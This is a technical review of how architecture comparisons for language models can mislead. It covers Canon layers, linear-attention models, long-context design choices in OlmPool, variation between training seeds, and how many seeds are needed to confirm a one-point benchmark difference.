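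That leaves the initialization, the optimizer and the learning rate as the most likely causes. Oversized embeddings, as in the original automaton experiment, are probably not the cause here. The models of Yamaguchi and colleagues use the same table for embeddings and the output layer, and a standard deviation of 1 would make the output scores far too large at the start. In the other study, synthetic data still helped at 1 billion tokens when all the weights had a standard deviation of 0.02, so a gain can occur without oversized embeddings if the starting weights don't suit the rest of the setup.

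### An experiment that could decide it

Yamaguchi and colleagues have released their checkpoints, so anyone could measure the models' loss on held-out text without training new ones. If the models trained on brackets first have no lower loss than the baselines, the studies' results on text prediction largely agree, and the dispute is about benchmarks.

Finding the cause would require repeating the larger study with different settings. A good choice is the 1-billion-parameter model on Marin, where brackets raised the benchmark average by 2 points. One version would train on 1 billion tokens of brackets and 21 billion of text, and the other on 22 billion tokens of text under one continuous schedule. Each would be trained with the original initialization and with the one that works best for the text-only model, using both AdamW and Muon, and the learning rate would be tuned separately in every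 case. With three seeds, this comes to 24 runs, which would take about a sixth of the compute that Yamaguchi and colleagues spent on their 3-billion-parameter experiments, not counting the tuning.

If bracket training helps with the original initialization but makes almost no difference with the better one, it was compensating for poor starting weights. If the benefit disappears only with Muon, the optimizer is the more likely cause. If benchmark scores improve in all four setups but validation loss does not, bracket training teaches the model something that barely affects its loss on ordinary text. If both improve in all four, the most likely explanation is one of the remaining differences, such as batch size or whether the model keeps its embeddings after the bracket phase.

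## Architecture comparisons: small budgets and variation between runs

That experiment would match everything except the factors under study, but even a well-matched comparison can lead to the wrong conclusion. The models may be too small, or trained too briefly, to show a difference that would appear with larger models or longer training. One run of each may also be too few to distinguish a real difference from chance. Both problems are common in architecture comparisons because large runs are expensive and few groups can afford to repeat them.

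### Near-ties at 100 billion tokens

Academic studies often compare architectures by training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) did this with transformers and the linear models Mamba2, gated linear attention (GLA) and Gated DeltaNet. A transformer keeps every earlier token available to attention, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. A linear model compresses earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size, so the work per token stays constant.

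When Allen-Zhu tuned the models carefully, GLA and Gated DeltaNet scored higher than in earlier papers, and most of the differences between architectures on tests of knowledge and common sense disappeared. At this scale, changing only the starting weights or data order can move accuracy by 2 to 4 points, so a reported gain of 2 points may be noise.

One design that showed no clear benefit for ordinary transformers was Allen-Zhu's own Canon layer. In a transformer, attention is the only way to move information between positions, even neighbouring ones. A Canon layer adds a direct connection. If hₜ is the network's internal vector at position t, the layer replaces it with

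h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃,

where the w are learned weights and ⊙ multiplies element by element. Each position thus receives a weighted mix of itself and the three positions before it. Suppose a text mentions "Ann Lee" and later "Ann" again. To predict "Lee", the network has to find the earlier word that followed "Ann". A Canon layer can copy information about "Ann" into the position of "Lee", where attention can find it. Adding Canon layers at four places in every transformer layer increases the number of parameters by only 0.07% to 0.15%.

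### The same designs at a trillion tokens

For Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. He had published the code and results by December 2025, before he finished writing the paper. The table compares transformers with and without Canon layers. The average covers 13 standard benchmarks, including MMLU.

| Parameters and tokens | Benchmark average | MMLU | Tokens saved |
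|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 / 58.9 | 44.5 / 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 / 58.7 | 45.5 / 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 / 63.8 | 53.2 / 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 / 67.7 | 60.6 / 62.4 | 28% |

The last column shows how much earlier the Canon model first reached the ordinary model's final MMLU score. MMLU scores jump by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints, so a lucky jump can make the lead look larger than it is. At 8 billion parameters the estimate is fairly stable, at 26% to 28% when Allen-Zhu smooths the curve. At 1.3 billion, moving the target score by one point can put the estimate anywhere from 21% to 46%. Canon layers also slow each training step, by about 13% in the original code, so training on 30% fewer tokens would take about 20% less time. Newer code has reduced the slowdown to 2% to 3%.

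Canon layers raised the benchmark average by a small but consistent 0.8 to 1.5 points. Allen-Zhu trained each model at two learning rates, and in all four settings the worse Canon run beat the better ordinary run. An 8-billion-parameter run takes about 40,000 GPU-hours and costs roughly $100,000, so he varied the learning rate instead of repeating runs with new seeds. The results show that the gain does not depend on one learning rate, but they are weaker evidence that it is not due to chance. If Canon layers made no difference, the chance of their winning all eight matched pairs would be 1 in 256, but this assumes the pairs are independent, and all the runs used a fixed seed.

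Allen-Zhu was testing his own design, so the strength of the baseline matters. His ordinary 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 2.5 points higher on ten benchmarks than a similar model that Nvidia had trained on the same data, so the baseline was probably not weak. The Canon models also differed from the baseline by encoding word position in only a quarter of the dimensions. The large runs can't separate the effect of this change from that of the Canon layers, so the gain can be attributed only to the combination.

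Allen-Zhu says he cannot tell whether the gain became visible because the larger study used at least ten times as many tokens or because it switched to a better corpus. In Nvidia's experiments, models trained on that corpus averaged 3 to 7 points higher on benchmarks than models trained on two other web corpora, a difference several times the effect of Canon layers. The 8-billion-parameter Canon model slightly outscored Llama 3.1 after training on a fifteenth as many tokens. But the ordinary transformer trained on the same corpus came within 0.6 points of Llama 3.1, so Canon layers explain only a small part of the saving in tokens.

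### When local mixing hides a difference

The linear models in the larger study show a confound in the architecture itself. GLA and Gated DeltaNet both store information in a matrix S. For each token, the network computes a key k, which works like an address, and a value v, the content to store. GLA lets the old memory fade and adds the new content:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ Diag(αₜ) + vₜkₜᵀ.

Gated DeltaNet first looks up what the memory already holds for that key, then writes only a correction:

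Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ.

Here α sets how much the memory retains and β sets how strongly it updates. To compare the two rules fairly, Allen-Zhu gave both models the same memory size and division of parameters between layers. He also replaced a resource-intensive component in both, so the versions in the study, GLA5 and GDN2, are partly his own.

Without Canon layers, GDN2 led on the benchmark average at every size, by 0.4 to 1.1 points. With them, the models were within 0.3 points of each other and their training losses were nearly the same. Much of the correction rule's benefit may therefore come from making recent tokens easier to use, which Canon layers do directly. GDN2 still led by a point on MMLU at 8 billion parameters, so the rule may also have another benefit.

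Both models also scored slightly higher than the Canon transformer, but the scoring method exaggerates this lead. The summary tables take each task's best score across learning rates, which favors models tested at more of them. At 1.3 and 3 billion parameters, the linear models had three learning rates and the transformers had two. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of three is on average 0.85 points above the mean and the better of two is 0.56 above it, which would give the linear models an advantage of about 0.3 points. GLA5's lead over the Canon transformer at 3 billion parameters was only 0.4 points. The comparisons between transformers with and without Canon layers avoid this problem because both had two learning rates.

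### Failures that the averages miss

The linear models were poor at retrieval despite their good benchmark scores. In Allen-Zhu's test, a prompt gives the birth years of five people in ordinary sentences, with unrelated Wikipedia text in between, and the model must then give the first person's year. Guessing among the five years would be right 20% of the time. The table shows accuracy in percent for the models with 8 billion parameters.

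| Tokens of unrelated text | Transformers | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 99 | At least 99 |
| 500 | At least 99.5 | 94.9 to 98.2 |
| 2,000 | Above 97 | At most 68.2 |
| 4,000 | 94.6 with Canon layers | At most 50.2 |

At 1.3 billion parameters, one linear model fell to 72.5% with only 500 tokens. The largest models declined steeply between 500 and 2,000 tokens. Short training texts can't explain the decline, since all the models had trained on texts of at least 4,096 tokens. Lack of memory is also unlikely to be the cause, because each layer of the largest linear models can store about a million numbers, far more than five names and years require. Allen-Zhu thinks the models are slow to learn what to keep, since the question comes only after the text.

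A common retrieval test did not reveal the problem. In this test, an odd sentence about a "special magic number" is placed in a long text, and at 500 tokens every model scored at least 99.4%. Such a sentence stands out, so a model can more easily learn to keep it. Perplexity did not reveal the problem either. At 8 billion parameters, every linear model predicted Wikipedia text better than the ordinary transformer did.

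Another test required two steps. A prompt might state that Ann was born in 1987 and Bob in the same year as Ann, then ask for Bob's birth year. With three possible years, guessing is right 33.3% of the time. Even without unrelated text, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared with 500 tokens of unrelated text. The models had to answer at once. Writing down the intermediate step would turn the question into two simple lookups, so this result only covers reasoning inside the network. Allen-Zhu expects larger models to learn this kind of reasoning. But when nearly every model is guessing, the test can't show which architecture is better. A study with larger runs would face the same problem with three steps.

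### Small synthetic tasks

Allen-Zhu's alternative is to train small models on artificial tasks that each isolate one skill.

| Task | Skill | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Reasoning in many steps | Follow a chain of links between items for up to 16 steps |
| Brevo | Reasoning along many branches | List everything that an item depends on, in a valid order |
| Capo | Storing facts | Memorise invented biographies |
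| Mano | Calculating with stored facts | Work out expressions such as (7 × 9) + (5 − 2) modulo 23, which is 20 |
| Lano | Language structure | Learn an artificial language with a hierarchical structure |

The models must answer without writing intermediate steps. Web text contains few clean examples of such reasoning, while a program can generate as many as needed at every level of difficulty. A model trained on two-step problems before eight-step ones learns more reliably than one that starts with eight-step problems. Skills that barely appear after a trillion tokens of web text therefore appear in models with under 100 million parameters. One such training run takes 10 to 128 GPU-hours.

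On these tasks, Canon layers at least doubled the number of reasoning steps a transformer could do, and raised GLA's from one to four. When every model had Canon layers, linear models stored about 40% more knowledge per parameter than transformers, but transformers could reason through two to four times as many steps. Several of these results match those from the large runs, including the benefit to transformers, the near-tie between GLA and Gated DeltaNet, and the poor retrieval of linear models. Some of these matches may not have been true predictions, because Allen-Zhu added the Gated DeltaNet experiments in a later version of Part 4.1, and the latest version already mentions early results from the larger models.

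Transformers did better on the synthetic tasks for multi-step reasoning, but the large models couldn't do such reasoning well enough to check whether the same holds for them. The synthetic tasks are therefore untested where they would be most useful. The ranking of architectures also varies from task to task, so a developer still has to decide how much each skill matters in a real model. Training details can also affect results on small artificial tasks, as in the experiments on forming questions, where the rule a model learned depended on the random seed and the mixture of training sentences.

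### Minor choices that add up

Transformers can also differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. In *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues trained OlmPool, a set of 26 transformers with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using about 170,000 GPU-hours in total. The models shared their data, data order, tokenizer and learning rate schedule. Each was trained on 140 billion tokens, then on another 10 billion from long texts, which is the usual way to prepare a model for long inputs.

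The researchers varied four choices, all of which appear in at least one of the Olmo, Llama and Qwen model families:

- normalizing the vectors that attention compares, which makes training more stable;
- grouped-query attention, which saves memory;
- sliding windows, which limit three of every four layers to the latest 4,096 tokens;
- pretraining on texts of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192.

On HELMET, a set of tests run here with inputs of about 32,000 tokens, scores ranged from 56.4 down to 29.9, a drop of 47%. The worst model combined three of the choices, and the choices also interacted. Sliding windows alone lowered the score by about 1 point, but adding them to models with grouped-query attention lowered it by 9 points on average. A study that tested sliding windows only on their own would have found them almost harmless.

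These differences hardly showed in the measures developers usually watch during pretraining. Training loss explained 29% of the variation in the later HELMET scores, and an average of 16 short benchmarks explained 17%. The number of the four choices a model used explained 67%. Longer training did not remove the differences. The worst design scored lower after 50 billion tokens of long texts than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion. Bertsch and colleagues followed two designs to 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, and the gap between them was smallest at the earliest test, after 70 billion.

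Among the 92 released models in the regression, those with grouped-query attention scored higher, probably because they were newer. In OlmPool's controlled runs, stronger forms of grouped-query attention generally lowered long-context scores. The two studies used different tests, but the controlled result makes it less likely that grouped-query attention itself improves a model.

OlmPool includes four pairs of models that differ only in their initial weights. HELMET scores within these pairs differ by 1.2, 3.6, 3.9 and 4.5 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points between runs. Random variation of this size could easily explain a 1-point effect from sliding windows, but it is far too small to explain a range of 26.5 points.

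### How much runs differ

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) describe the largest public collection of repeated runs for small left-to-right models in *PolyPythias*. They added 45 runs to the Pythia suite, nine new seeds for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each seed changed both the starting weights and how the training text was divided and ordered.

Average accuracy was mostly stable across seeds. Of the 50 runs, including the originals, only two were clear outliers. Both had 410 million parameters and showed spikes in training loss followed by lower accuracy. Their parameter statistics became abnormal long before their scores fell. But predicting the final result reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so the method would have saved little compute.

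Two of the 50 runs were bad, and both were among the ten runs of the largest model. If a fifth of runs went wrong, a comparison of two architectures with one run each would include at least one bad run 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). Ten runs are too few to estimate that rate well, and how often runs of even larger models go wrong can't be estimated from this collection.

Runs with similar average scores can also answer individual questions differently. Agreement between seeds on individual questions settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the smallest models' word probabilities differed about as much at the end of training as at the start, even though these models had all become much better at predicting text. A similar loss therefore doesn't mean that two runs have learned the same thing.

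Researchers can also mistake seed differences for real effects and publish them, as could have happened with the gains and losses from bracket training. In *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (Shen and Li, 2026), most of an effect disappeared with new seeds. Shen and Li trained looped models, which pass text through the same layers many times. The full training calculation works backwards through every repetition, but developers can save compute by working back through only the last few. Shen and Li compared going back four repetitions with going back eight, and used the time saved by the shorter method for more training.

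At the largest budget, the two methods' average scores on 22 tasks differed by 2.25 points in the first group of seeds. In the replication group, the difference was only 0.25 points, and which method scored higher varied between individual runs. A study that stopped after the first group could have reported a gain that was mostly due to chance.

The difference in loss was much clearer. At the smallest budget, the shorter method had a lower loss with all five seeds, by 0.011 to 0.020. The average difference was over four times its standard deviation between seeds, so even one pair of runs would probably have shown the same ranking. But with four times as much training, the advantage shrank for all four seeds tested, and the longer method had the lower loss for three of them. Running more seeds at the smallest budget would have increased confidence in the original ranking without revealing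 this change.

### How many seeds for one point?

A short calculation shows what it would take to confirm a difference of one benchmark point. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation σ, and each architecture gets n seeds. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of

σ√(2/n).

A common standard is to accept a false difference only 5% of the time and to detect a real difference of size δ 80% of the time. For this, δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the first condition plus 0.84 for the second), which gives

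n ≈ 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ².

The table applies this to a one-point difference, with Allen-Zhu's estimate of $100,000 per run for 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

| Standard deviation between runs | Seeds per architecture | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 4 | $0.8 million |
| 1 point | 16 | $3.2 million |
| 2.5 points (HELMET in OlmPool) | About 98 | About $20 million |

When only a few seeds are needed, the true number is somewhat higher, because researchers also have to estimate σ from the same runs. Halving the difference to be detected, to half a point, would quadruple every figure. Even at a standard deviation of 0.5, confirming the 0.8-point gain from Canon layers at 8 billion parameters would take about six seeds per design and cost $1.2 million. The consistent gains at smaller sizes make these repeated runs less necessary but don't replace them.

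Averaging over more tasks reduces noise with less compute. If 13 tasks each varied independently by 1.5 points, their average would vary by 0.4 points. But the tasks don't vary fully independently, because a run that goes wrong, like the two PolyPythias outliers, tends to do worse on many of them.

Pairing the runs can also reduce the number of seeds needed. If both architectures start from the same weights and train on the same text in the same order, some of the random variation affects both equally. A correlation of ρ between their scores multiplies that number by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 would halve it. Using smaller models reduces the cost much more. A run with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens would take about 700 GPU-hours, or under $2,000 at the same rate, so 16 seeds for each of two architectures would cost around $56,000. That would settle the comparison at that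 scale, but it wouldn't show whether the result holds at a trillion tokens.

### The same seed with different starting weights

Using the same seed for both architectures does not guarantee a matched pair. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the BabyLM challenge. The team's AI research system designed and ran the experiments, one of which tested whether removing a network's position-related attention terms changed the benefit of training on short restatements of a text instead of exact repeats.

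The two networks had 140 parameter tensors (blocks of weights) in common. Although both used the same seed, 53 of these tensors started with different values. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, and the program draws from that sequence as it builds each part of the network. Leaving out one part changes which numbers the later parts receive.

The effect of removing the attention terms on the benefit of restatements was first estimated at −0.69. After the system copied the shared weights from one network to the other, the estimate was +0.07, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. The smaller network still performed worse overall.

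Different starting weights don't favour either architecture on average, so their effect would cancel out over many seeds. With one or a few seeds, it can look like an effect of the design. The same problem can arise whenever one model has a component that the other lacks, as in the comparisons of transformers with and without Canon layers. Copying the shared weights from one model to the other takes almost no compute, and researchers can check that they match before training starts.
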